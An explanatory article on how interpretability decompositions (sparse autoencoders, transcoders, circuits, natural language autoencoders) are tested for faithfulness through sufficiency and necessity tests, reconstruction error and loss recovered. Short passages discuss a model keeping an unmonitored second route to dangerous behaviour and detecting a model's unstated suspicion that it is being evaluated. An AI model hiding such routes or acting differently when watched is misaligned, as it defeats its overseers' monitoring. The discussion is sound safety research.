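# Sufficiency and necessity tests for the faithfulness of interpretability decompositions

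## Decompositions, faithfulness and the two directions of test

A neural network turns an input into an output through a very long series of multiplications and additions learned in training. Interpretability research tries to work out what these steps do together. One large branch of it, mechanistic interpretability, splits a network's internal activity or its weights into parts that a person can study one at a time. A vector or matrix can be split in endless ways, most of which have nothing to do with how the network arrives at its answers, so researchers have to test the parts they propose. A sufficiency test keeps only the proposed parts and checks whether the network still behaves as before. A necessity test removes those parts and checks whether the behaviour disappears. A set of parts can pass one of these tests and fail the other.

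### Activations and four ways of splitting a network

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and runs them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a vector of numbers called an activation. Every layer contains attention heads, which carry information from one position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Both read the main activation and add their output to it. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) trained a four-layer language model whose main activation has 768 entries at each position.

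An MLP's neurons, the individual numbers inside it, are hard to interpret one at a time because a single neuron often responds to many unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore use decompositions, which describe a network's activations, computations or weights as a combination of simpler parts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network trained to decompose an activation *h* by rebuilding it from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. An encoder computes a list of coefficients *z*, most of them zero, and a decoder returns the reconstruction *ĥ* = *b* + *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *b* is a constant vector. Each dictionary entry, a direction together with the rule for when it is active, is called a feature. The difference *h* − *ĥ* is the residual. Training rewards a small residual and few active features, which, as Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues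 (2026) point out in their survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, is different from rewarding the recovery of structure that is really there.

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) describes a transcoder as a wide, sparsely active stand-in for an MLP that has to produce the MLP's output from its input. It therefore splits up the layer's computation, whereas an SAE reconstructs a single activation vector, and this difference matters for tracing causes. Suppose that a feature for Polish surnames, located before an MLP, seems to switch on another feature after it. With an SAE on either side, a researcher can establish the link on one input but cannot tell whether English surnames would do the same on another, because the original MLP still sits in between. With transcoders, the contribution of an earlier feature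 to a later one is the earlier feature's activation on the given input multiplied by the dot product of its output direction with the later feature's input direction. The dot product is fixed and holds for every input, provided that the transcoders accurately imitate the MLPs they replace.

A circuit is a subset of a model's parts that researchers claim carries out a particular task. The rest of the model is the complement. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The circuit contains 26 heads and 1.1% of all pairs of head and token position. Some heads detect the repeated name, others steer attention away from it, and the Name Mover Heads copy the remaining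 name to the output. Circuits can also consist of neurons. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) built circuits from single MLP neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, and about 200 neurons reproduced almost all of the model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement.

Finally, parameter decomposition splits the weights, the fixed numbers set by training. The approach goes back to *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which proposed finding components that add up to the model's weights, with only a few needed for any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix as a sum of simple (rank-one) matrices plus a small leftover that makes the sum exact. They split 24 matrices into 38,912 of these pieces. Only about 10,000 had any effect, and an average token position uses 205.

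These claims differ in scope. An accurate SAE identifies what an activation contains, but not how the network produced it or which of its contents later layers use. A circuit describes what the network uses, but usually only on one narrow task. A single parameter decomposition has to hold on every input.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects what the model actually computes. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind to give the judge.

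People cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspection, since anyone who could tell whether it matched the model would already understand the model and not need the explanation. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because the highlighted punctuation would alert them to errors, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decided.

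The same caution applies to features. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at the text that most strongly activated 50 transcoder features and 50 SAE features, without knowing which was which, and found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features. These counts measure plausibility. The researchers measured fidelity separately, by replacing the MLP with the transcoder and recording how much worse the model became at predicting text.

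Faithfulness also comes in degrees. Any explanation simplifies, so it will depart from the model on some inputs, and Jacovi and Goldberg consider it unproductive to keep refuting methods by counterexample. They prefer to ask how faithful an explanation is, for which tasks and in which region of the input space. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) shows that a measure of the degree of faithfulness depends on choices about how to compare the explanation's states with the model's, which interventions to try and how often, and how to combine the comparisons into a score.

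The distinction between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) draw in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, poses more of a problem for the tests. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over some distribution of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations layer by layer. Two programs can sort the same lists using different algorithms, so an accurate description of how one works can be wrong about the other. To infer matching mechanisms from matching outputs, an evaluator needs something like Jacovi and Goldberg's "model assumption", which holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. They list it among the assumptions behind existing evaluations and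 take no position on its merits, but the sorting programs are a counterexample if it is taken literally.

### Keeping the parts and removing them

Interventions give somewhat more direct evidence about the mechanism, because the experimenter changes something inside the network and observes the effect. The basic intervention is ablation, which replaces a part's activation with a value that should carry no information about the task. This value can be zero, the part's average activation over many inputs, or its activation on a different input, and the choice can change the result considerably.

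A sufficiency test ablates everything except the parts included in the explanation and checks whether the behaviour remains. A necessity test ablates those parts instead and checks whether the behaviour disappears.

Borrowing activations from a different input requires a pair of inputs. The clean input is the one under study. The corrupted input resembles it but differs in details that change or remove the right answer. For example, "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for" keeps the grammar of the Mary and John sentence but has no right answer. The experimenter can damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, in either case by replacing activations in the circuit or in its complement. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists the four combinations and the result each should give if the circuit is right. The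 last column below adds the property of the circuit that each combination tests.

| Input to the model | Intervention | Expected result | Property of the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Ablate the circuit | Destroy performance | Necessity |
| Corrupted | Restore clean activations in the circuit | Restore performance | Sufficiency |
| Clean | Ablate the complement | Maintain performance | Sufficiency |
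| Corrupted | Restore clean activations in the complement | Maintain failure | Necessity |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call the damaging direction noising and the repairing direction denoising. They write that denoising shows which activations are sufficient to restore a behaviour, that noising shows which are necessary to maintain it, and that neither result implies the other. This matches the table as long as the experimenter acts on the circuit itself. Acting on the complement swaps the two readings, so if noising everything outside the circuit leaves the behaviour intact, the circuit is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend this experiment for confirming a candidate circuit.

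Of the two sufficiency tests in the table, maintaining performance with the complement ablated is stricter than restoring performance. Heimersheim and Nanda use a made-up model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer turns the combination into "Prize". A proposed circuit consisting of the neuron alone passes the restoration test, because the model outputs "Prize" when the experimenter runs it on random words and restores the neuron's clean activation. But the neuron had that activation only because the head had copied "Nobel" on the clean run. The same proposal fails when the experimenter runs the clean input and ablates everything except the neuron, because this removes the head's contribution. Restoring performance therefore shows that the parts form a complete cross-section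 of the route from input to output, while maintaining performance with the complement ablated requires the whole route.

The usual sufficiency test switches off the entire complement together, which is only one of very many possible settings. Bushnaq and colleagues require that every subset of components that includes the important ones be sufficient to compute the output. They require this because two components may cancel each other out, so that removing both changes nothing but removing either one alone changes the output. An explanation that omits both may pass the usual test, but under the stricter requirement both count as important.

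### Two parts joined by OR or by AND

The difference between the tests is easiest to see in a model with two parts, A and B, whose results feed into a third component that produces the output. Wang and colleagues used an OR of two redundant circuits to explain why reproducing the behaviour is not enough, and Heimersheim and Nanda added an AND for comparison. A score of 1 means the behaviour is fully present, and 0 means it is absent.

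| How A and B combine | Keep only A | Remove A | Keep both | Remove both | Verdict on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR: either is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Sufficient, not necessary |
| AND: the output needs both | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Necessary, not sufficient |
| Sum: each adds half | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Partly sufficient, partly necessary |

Under OR, either A or B alone produces the behaviour, so removing A has no effect. Under AND, A alone does not produce the behaviour, and removing A eliminates it. The third row is included because real scores usually fall between these extremes. It corresponds to what *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) calls an ADDER gate.

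If a model is split into two parts, A and B, removing A is the same experiment as keeping only B. Likewise, a necessity test of any circuit is a sufficiency test of its complement, the rest of the model, except that the desired result is failure rather than success. The circuit is necessary to the extent that its complement cannot perform the task alone.

The example also shows how a search can go wrong. Researchers often look for a circuit by changing one component at a time. If A and B are joined by OR, noising A has no effect because B still works, noising B has no effect because A still works, and both look irrelevant. If they are joined by AND, it is denoising that misses them, since repairing one leaves the other broken. Chen and colleagues observe that most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, and that these methods therefore recover OR gates only in part or not at all. They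 also work out what a circuit can leave out. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs all the connections of each AND gate but only one connection of each OR gate. For the smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour it is the other way round: all of each OR gate, one connection of each AND gate. Someone who optimises for a small circuit and a single test will thus tend to get half of some gates. (Their analysis assumes that each gate feeds the output directly, which is a simplification.)

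Real models contain something close to OR gates. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small, performance fell by only 5% because other heads, which do not normally copy the name, took over. Their 26-head circuit includes eight of these backup heads. Heimersheim and Nanda note that such compensation is usually lossy, citing a study in which the backup replaced about 70% of the original component's contribution. In that case, removing the original component causes a drop equal to only 30% of its contribution, which is visible but could easily be mistaken for a sign that the component plays a minor role.

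A safety argument that draws on interpretability often has to rule something out, for instance that a model has a second route to a dangerous behaviour besides the one its developers have found and now monitor. If either route alone can produce the behaviour, the known route passes every sufficiency test, but the behaviour can still occur when that route is switched off.

### Sufficient for what, and necessary where?

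Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that a part's necessity and sufficiency have to be interpreted relative to the interventions and contexts tested, and there are three things to specify.

The result of a test depends first on the set of inputs, including the corrupted ones. An experiment that swaps activations between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that handle the difference between the two people. It will miss components that represent that the sentence is about a political leader, because their activations are the same in both runs and swapping them changes nothing. Those components may well be necessary for the answer. A result from one family of prompts also doesn't show how the model behaves on others.

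The result of a test also depends on how researchers measure the behaviour. In the Mary and John task, they usually take the difference between the model's raw scores (logits) for the two names. A component that raises both scores equally, for example because it has detected that a name should come next, does not affect this difference and so counts as unnecessary. The same component matters if researchers measure the probability of "Mary" instead.

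A claim that a component is necessary also depends on how the component is removed. Ablating with zeros deletes everything the component carries, whereas ablating with an average over similar sentences preserves whatever those sentences have in common. Miller and colleagues therefore advise using zeros if the circuit is meant to include the mechanism that decides to output a name, and averages if the researcher takes that decision as given. In their view, the task and the ablation method are inseparable. A claim that A is necessary is thus incomplete unless it specifies both, and two researchers who disagree about A may have different tasks or ablation methods in mind.

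### The same words for different scores

The vocabulary adds to the difficulty because several central terms, "faithfulness" above all, are also names for particular scores. In some papers, faithfulness means how well a circuit performs alone. In the transcoder work, it is a term in the training objective. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), the direct predecessor of Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it is the requirement that the components sum to the original weights, which an arbitrary cut of the weights would also satisfy. Bushnaq and colleagues now call this property parameter-faithfulness, and they use mechanistic faithfulness for the requirement about subsets of components described above.

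Research on text classifiers uses its own pair of terms, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that highlight the words behind their decisions, scores the highlighted words on both. Each score is a drop in the model's confidence, so a low sufficiency score means that the words are sufficient.

| Name of the score | Used by | What it measures | Good value |
|---|---|---|---|
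| Faithfulness | Wang and colleagues | Gap between the whole model's task score and the circuit's | Near 0 |
| Faithfulness | Arora and colleagues | Share of the model's task score that the circuit alone keeps | Near 1 |
| Faithfulness loss | Dunefsky and colleagues | Squared error between the transcoder's output and the MLP's | Near 0 |
| Faithfulness | *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* | Whether the components sum to the original weights | Exact sum |
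| Completeness | Wang and colleagues | Gap between circuit and model after removing the same parts from both | Near 0 for every choice of parts |
| Completeness | Arora and colleagues | Share of the task score that remains after removing the circuit | Near 0 |
| Completeness | Chen and colleagues | Distance between the model's output with and without the circuit | Large |
| Comprehensiveness | *ERASER* | Drop in confidence after removing the highlighted words | Large |
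| Sufficiency | *ERASER* | Drop in confidence when only the highlighted words remain | Near 0 |

This list is not exhaustive. Arora and colleagues also use "completeness" to mean that total importance stays the same from layer to layer in their method of ranking neurons. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), one sense of completeness is that a circuit still performs its task on prompts that were not used to select it.

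These differences can change whether a circuit passes. If someone proposes A alone as the circuit in the AND model, removing A brings the score to 0, so the circuit has perfect completeness as Arora and colleagues measure it, even though half of the mechanism is missing. The same circuit fails the criterion of Wang and colleagues, because it scores 0 and the model scores 1 before anything is removed. Arora and colleagues also report faithfulness, which is 0 in this case, so a reader can see the mistake from the two scores together but not from completeness alone.

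## Reconstruction error

The test of a sparse autoencoder that needs the least compute compares its input vector with its output vector. A researcher runs the language model on a large body of text and records the activation *h* at one layer for each token. The encoder turns *h* into a few active features, and the decoder combines these into the reconstruction *ĥ*. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared entries of the residual *h* − *ĥ*, averaged over all tokens. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Their input and output vectors each have 2,304 entries, and between about 80 and 320 of the 73,728 features are active for each token.

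Training minimises the same error, with a penalty that keeps the number of active features low. The standard loss is

loss = average of ( ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁ )

where ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² is the squared error on one activation, ‖*z*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, and λ is a number the researcher chooses. Raising λ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The penalty applies to every coefficient, so it pushes even the correct ones towards zero, an effect called shrinkage. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, kept the same features active in a small autoencoder of this kind and refitted only their coefficients. The coefficients rose by 22.5%, and most of the shortfall in reconstruction disappeared. A poor score can therefore come from coefficients that are too small, even if the directions are right.

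Newer designs control sparsity in other ways. TopK keeps the *k* largest coefficients for each input and drops the penalty. BatchTopK fixes the total number of active features across a batch, so some inputs can have more than others. JumpReLU uses a learned threshold below which a feature counts as inactive. A Matryoshka autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation several times, first from a small part of the dictionary, then from successively larger parts that each contain the last, up to the whole dictionary.

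The size of the raw error depends on the size of the activations, so researchers usually report explained variance instead:

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average activation. A perfect reconstruction scores 1. An autoencoder that always outputs *h̄* scores 0, and one that does worse gets a negative score.

Reconstruction error tests sufficiency only for the activation vector. The researcher keeps what the dictionary accounts for, discards the residual and measures how much of the activation remains. The formula doesn't include the later layers or the model's output, and it weights an error of a given size equally in every direction, whether or not the rest of the network uses that direction. (Loss recovered, covered in the next section, does take the output into account.) Training also minimises reconstruction error, so a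 good score mostly confirms that the training worked.

### Variance is not importance

Suppose an activation has two coordinates, *h₁* and *h₂*, that vary independently around zero. The variance of *h₁* is 99 and that of *h₂* is 1, so the total is 100. The model's output is *h₂*.

| Decomposition keeps | Reconstruction | Average squared error | Explained variance | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *h₁* | (*h₁*, 0) | 1 | 1 − 1/100 = 0.99 | Always 0 |
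| *h₂* | (0, *h₂*) | 99 | 1 − 99/100 = 0.01 | Exactly right |

Anyone choosing between these decompositions by explained variance would pick the one that destroys the behaviour.

The score can also change while the model's behaviour stays the same. Dividing *h₁* by 10 reduces its variance from 99 to 0.99. The output is unaffected because the model doesn't use *h₁*, but each coordinate now accounts for about half of the variance. The score of 0.99 therefore depended on the scale of *h₁*.

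A small residual offers some protection against error in the output. If the output is a weighted sum of the activation's entries, its error is the same weighted sum of the residual's entries, so a large error requires large weights or a large residual. An exact reconstruction preserves everything. But deciding what counts as small is difficult. In the example, the residual accounts for 1% of the activation's variance but 100% of the output's.

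Trained networks show a milder version of this. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024), in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, trained a small network on strings of 32 ones and zeros to answer two unrelated questions, an easy one (whether a particular input was 1) and a hard one (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The network learned to answer both perfectly on strings it had not seen, and it computed both answers from its last hidden layer in the same way. Yet the easy answer accounted for over 50% of the variance in that layer and the hard one for only around 5%, according to the summary in Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Representation biases*. A plot of the layer along the two directions with the most variance shows two clusters, split entirely by the easy answer.

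The share of variance that a feature occupies depends partly on the order in which the network learned the two questions. When the researchers taught it the hard question first, the gap narrowed, although the easy answer still dominated. An autoencoder trained on squared error would reduce its error roughly ten times as much by reconstructing the easy answer as by reconstructing the hard one, even though each accounts for half of the network's task.

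### Known features that autoencoders miss

The true features of a real language model are unknown, so a dictionary can't be checked against them. Korznikov and colleagues therefore made artificial activations from features they chose. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Each activation was a sum of about 20 of these directions, multiplied by coefficients of varying size. They trained four types of autoencoder (TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka), giving each a dictionary of exactly 3,200 entries and a target of 20 active features. To measure recovery, they found the closest direction in the learned dictionary to each true direction, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.

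In the long-tailed setting, which is closer to what researchers see in language models, the most common features fired on about one activation in 16 and the rarest on about one in 300,000. All four autoencoders reached an explained variance of about 0.71, but BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features, and TopK recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent.

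The loss favors frequent features because it is an average over activations. Representing a feature correctly lowers the error only on the activations where it fires, so a feature that fires 20,000 times as often lowers the total error by about 20,000 times as much. In this experiment, the rarest half of the features produce only about 0.7% of all firings, so an autoencoder could miss all of these features and lose almost no explained variance. This is a problem for safety work, where the feature of interest may well fire rarely.

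Frequency can't be the whole explanation, though. In the constant-probability setting, where every feature fired on 0.625% of activations, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained roughly two thirds of the variance. They recovered almost none of the true features, while TopK recovered 99.9% of them. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 true features had a match with a cosine similarity above 0.8.

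The failures occur because, with 3,200 directions in only 100 dimensions, many different dictionaries can get fairly close to any given activation by combining 20 entries. The loss does not distinguish the true dictionary from the others until the fit is nearly perfect. Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its hard limit on the number of entries used for each input, which allows fewer alternatives.

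That success depends on knowing the right limit. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite another synthetic experiment, with 128 true features, in which TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 coefficients but only 23.4% when it kept 50. Bal found the same sensitivity in a toy network that squeezed 22 features into 8 dimensions, and measured the reconstruction error alongside it:

| Coefficients kept by TopK | Reconstruction error | True features recovered |
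|---|---|---|
| 13 | 0.00031 | 11% |
| 9 | 0.00060 | 23% |
| 6 | 0.00166 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.01064 | 100% |

The autoencoder that recovered everything had about 34 times the error of the one that recovered the least. Part of this gap is expected because more active features always make a vector easier to rebuild, so a fair comparison holds their number fixed. When Bal compared TopK with the penalty-based design at about four active features, the one with the lower error also recovered more. But in a real model nobody knows how many features should be active, and choosing by reconstruction error alone will always favour more.

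One could object that 0.71 is not a high score. The artificial activations contain no noise, so the true dictionary with the right coefficients would score 1, and the test did in a sense detect that something was missing. This is fair, but it relies on knowing the ceiling. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, fully trained BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders with 160 active features reached 0.85, and no one can say how much of the remaining 0.15 is structure they failed to find. (Autoencoders whose directions the researchers had held close to random values got to 0.79, a result that a later section takes up.)

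The features in that experiment also fire independently, unlike real ones. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) is a larger test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some of its features tend to fire together, and some can fire only when a more general feature does, as "golden retriever" would only fire with "dog". Matryoshka autoencoders matched the true features best despite poor explained variance. Matching Pursuit autoencoders, which choose features one at a time to fit what earlier choices left over, improved reconstruction without learning the true features. Feature directions must overlap when there are more features than dimensions, and Matching Pursuit exploits the resulting noise to improve reconstruction.

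Korznikov and colleagues ran their own four autoencoders on the same benchmark and got a different ranking. With 20 active features, TopK had the highest explained variance (0.90) and the highest average similarity to the true features (0.64), while Matryoshka had the lowest of both (0.77 and 0.31). The two groups used different training settings and different measures of recovery, so it is still unclear from this benchmark which design is better, or even whether higher explained variance goes with better features. Either way, a high explained variance does not show that an autoencoder has found the true features. In the rerun, BatchTopK had an explained variance of 0.89 with 100 active features, but its average similarity to the true features was only 0.49.

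### Rebuilding an activation from text

Once an SAE is trained, someone still has to work out what each feature means. A natural language autoencoder skips this step by using English text instead of a list of coefficients. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026) and applied it to three Claude models.

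It has two components, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation where it would normally receive a word, and writes four or five short passages describing the activation. The reconstructor, which is cut off at the layer the activation came from, takes only this text as input and produces a vector. The loss is again the average squared difference between the original and the rebuilt vector. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, while the verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning that rewards descriptions more the better the reconstructor can rebuild the activation from them.

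This loss does not require the text to be readable or true. Unmodified copies of the model wrote nonsense when given an activation, so the researchers first trained both components on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. The summaries alone brought explained variance to between 0.3 and 0.4. Further training, with a penalty for drifting too far from the initial way of writing, raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. In some early runs without the summaries, the text became garbled while explained variance rose.

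A score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40% of the variance undescribed, and the two-coordinate example applies to that remainder as much as to an SAE's residual. Unlike an SAE's coefficients, which are just numbers, a text description can also contain false claims.

### Picking out a state and describing it

Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a sentence can contain enough information to identify an activation without giving a true account of what the activation does. Suppose an activation is described as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of those words to locate the vector. If so, deleting the part about softening bad news would leave the reconstruction score unchanged. Replacing that part with a false claim, such as that the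 model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only by however far the new wording moves the rebuilt vector. Changing the activation inside the model would distinguish the three versions, because only the true one predicts what the model will then do.

They concede that this is a limiting case. In practice, most changes of wording will move the vector somewhat, and the score will fall if the vector moves the wrong way. But they deny that the score falls because the claim is false. A false claim scores as well as a true one if its wording leads to nearly the same vector.

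Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use other evidence besides the reconstruction score. Their best-known check starts with a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 followed with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the verbalizer's text already mentioned a rabbit repeatedly. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor, took the difference between the two vectors and added it to the model's activation at the line break. When the added vector was large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

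This worked about half the time, and some of the lines came out garbled. The researchers also tried a more direct method, replacing the activation with the vector rebuilt from the edited text. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked consistently on the older Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located rhyme planning. The researchers suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer or be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be too imperfect.

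Inserting the word "mouse" might just make the model more likely to write "mouse", a problem that a second edit avoids. The researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt indicating that even numbers earned a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the verbalizer's text and added the resulting difference to the activation. The model gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random vector. But the setting is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public interface.

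Šekrst and Geld accept both results but deny that they support the reconstruction score. The word "mouse" leads the reconstructor to a different region of activation space, but finding out what that region does required an experiment on the model. A misleading word that led to the same region would have scored just as well. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read the reward experiment as evidence that the model holds a belief about its situation, but Šekrst and Geld think that a representation of the instructions, or a mere disposition towards certain outputs, would respond to the edit in the same way.

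Šekrst and Geld are right about the score itself. The rabbit result still supports that particular description, because the text predicted the effect of an intervention and the predicted effect occurred about half the time. How far this evidence carries over to untested descriptions depends on how reliable the verbalizer is in general.

Some of the evidence on that point comes from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts or translating them into French lowered explained variance only slightly, so the verbalizer does not seem to be passing information in a hidden code. Deleting a single true claim about the input text hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, which suggests that truth has some effect on the score. But deleting a false claim related to the text also hurt more than deleting an unrelated false claim. Šekrst and Geld take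 this as a sign that the score depends on how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims do best because they are usually the closest. They add that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while the reconstruction improved. None of the deleted claims concerned what the model was thinking or intending, so the experiment does not directly test the claims that matter most to an auditor.

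Newer results suggest that reconstruction is a useful guide early in training and a weaker one later. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several of these autoencoders on Qwen3-8B, an open model. For almost every way of phrasing the question, Qwen guessed a writer's native language or age group, or the period of a book, more accurately from the autoencoders' descriptions of its activations than from the text. All the evaluations they tracked improved over the first 100 rounds of training. After that, scores for identifying a book's period and for revealing how the model had solved a maths problem fell, even as reconstruction continued to improve. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that such information contributes little to rebuilding the vector, so training gradually replaces it with details that contribute more.

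They also tried to reward truth directly. For the last 50 rounds, another language model checked the descriptions against the input text, adding to the reward for true claims and subtracting for false ones. The claims became much more accurate, and most other scores worsened only a little, if at all. But applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The reward also works only for claims that someone can check against the text.

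There is usually no such reference for claims about the model's own thinking. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether their method could detect that a model suspects it is being evaluated when it does not say so. Descriptions of this suspicion appeared more often on evaluations than in ordinary use, and less often after the researchers made the prompts more realistic. They also became more frequent when the researchers pushed the model's activations towards awareness of being tested, and less frequent when they pushed them away from it. Šekrst and Geld reply that an internal state which only registered an artificial-looking prompt would pass all of these checks. They agree that descriptions should be treated as hypotheses, but think this advice is hardest to follow where it matters most, because nobody can directly observe whether a production model suspects a test or has a hidden goal.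 They also fault Anthropic's publicity for encouraging a stronger reading. Its *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), for example, has the subtitle "Turning Claude's thoughts into text".

Their remedy builds on the rabbit experiment. A researcher would edit the part of a description that states what the activation does and run both versions through the reconstructor. If the rebuilt vector stays the same, the score is no evidence for that part, and the researcher should mark it as unverified. If the vector changes, the researcher can add the difference to the model's activation and check whether the behaviour changes as the edited text predicts.

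## Running the model on the reconstruction

A researcher can test how much the residual affects the model's predictions by leaving it out. The model runs normally up to the chosen layer and computes an activation *h* at each token position. The researcher then replaces every *h* with its reconstruction *ĥ*, which is called splicing, and changes nothing else in the model. The later layers predict the next token from these reconstructions.

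This is a sufficiency test. Unlike explained variance, it penalises an error only if the error changes the prediction. In the earlier example, the decomposition that keeps *h₁* explains 99% of the variance but fails this test completely, because the output depends only on the small coordinate *h₂*.

### Loss recovered and its baseline

Researchers usually measure the quality of the predictions by cross-entropy loss. For one token, this is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and researchers average it over a large body of text. To judge how serious an increase in loss is, they compare it with the damage from ablating the activation altogether:

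loss recovered = (ablated loss − spliced loss) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

*Resurrecting the Salmon* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby, 2025) ablates with zeros, so an autoencoder that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used suite of tests for SAEs, relies on loss recovered to measure how well an autoencoder preserves the model's behaviour.

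Suppose that the intact model has a loss of 3.0, that splicing in the reconstruction raises it to 3.2, and that replacing the activations with zeros raises it to 12.0. Loss recovered is then (12.0 − 3.2) / (12.0 − 3.0) = 8.8 / 9.0, or 97.8%. Now suppose that replacing every activation with the average activation gives a loss of only 5.0. With this baseline, the same decomposition scores (5.0 − 3.2) / (5.0 − 3.0) = 1.8 / 2.0, or 90%. The gap between the two baselines widens as the reconstruction gets worse:

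| Spliced loss | Loss recovered, zero baseline (12.0) | Loss recovered, mean baseline (5.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 100% | 100% |
| 3.2 | 97.8% | 90% |
| 4.0 | 88.9% | 50% |
| 5.0 | 77.8% | 0% |

The last row describes an autoencoder that outputs the same average vector whatever the text. It captures no features, yet it scores 77.8% when zero ablation is the baseline. Zero ablation is easy to beat because the later layers never received anything like a zero vector in training. In this example, the zero-ablated model does worse than a model that gives every token in a 50,000-token vocabulary the same probability, which would have a loss of about 10.8.

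The zero baseline is still in use. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) describes the SAEBench version, which assigns a score of 0 to a model whose main activation is all zeros. A percentage is therefore hard to interpret on its own, and a reader needs the three losses used to calculate it to recompute the score with another baseline.

The result also depends on where the reconstruction is inserted. Replacing the main activation forces everything the earlier layers computed through the autoencoder, whereas replacing only one MLP's output leaves the rest of the main activation untouched, so less information can be lost.

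### Training compute and output distributions

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) illustrates the problem with the zero baseline. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on activations from GPT-4, and it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. They considered this figure uninformative, because even a very poor account of the model's behaviour can score highly against zeros. They proposed instead to measure how much training compute it would take to produce a model with the same loss as the spliced one, which came to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

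The two figures are compatible because, late in training, lowering the loss slightly takes a great deal of compute. If multiplying the compute by ten lowers the loss by 0.2, then the splice in the example above, which raised the loss from 3.0 to 3.2, makes the model only as good as one trained with 90% less compute, even though it recovers 97.8% of the loss.

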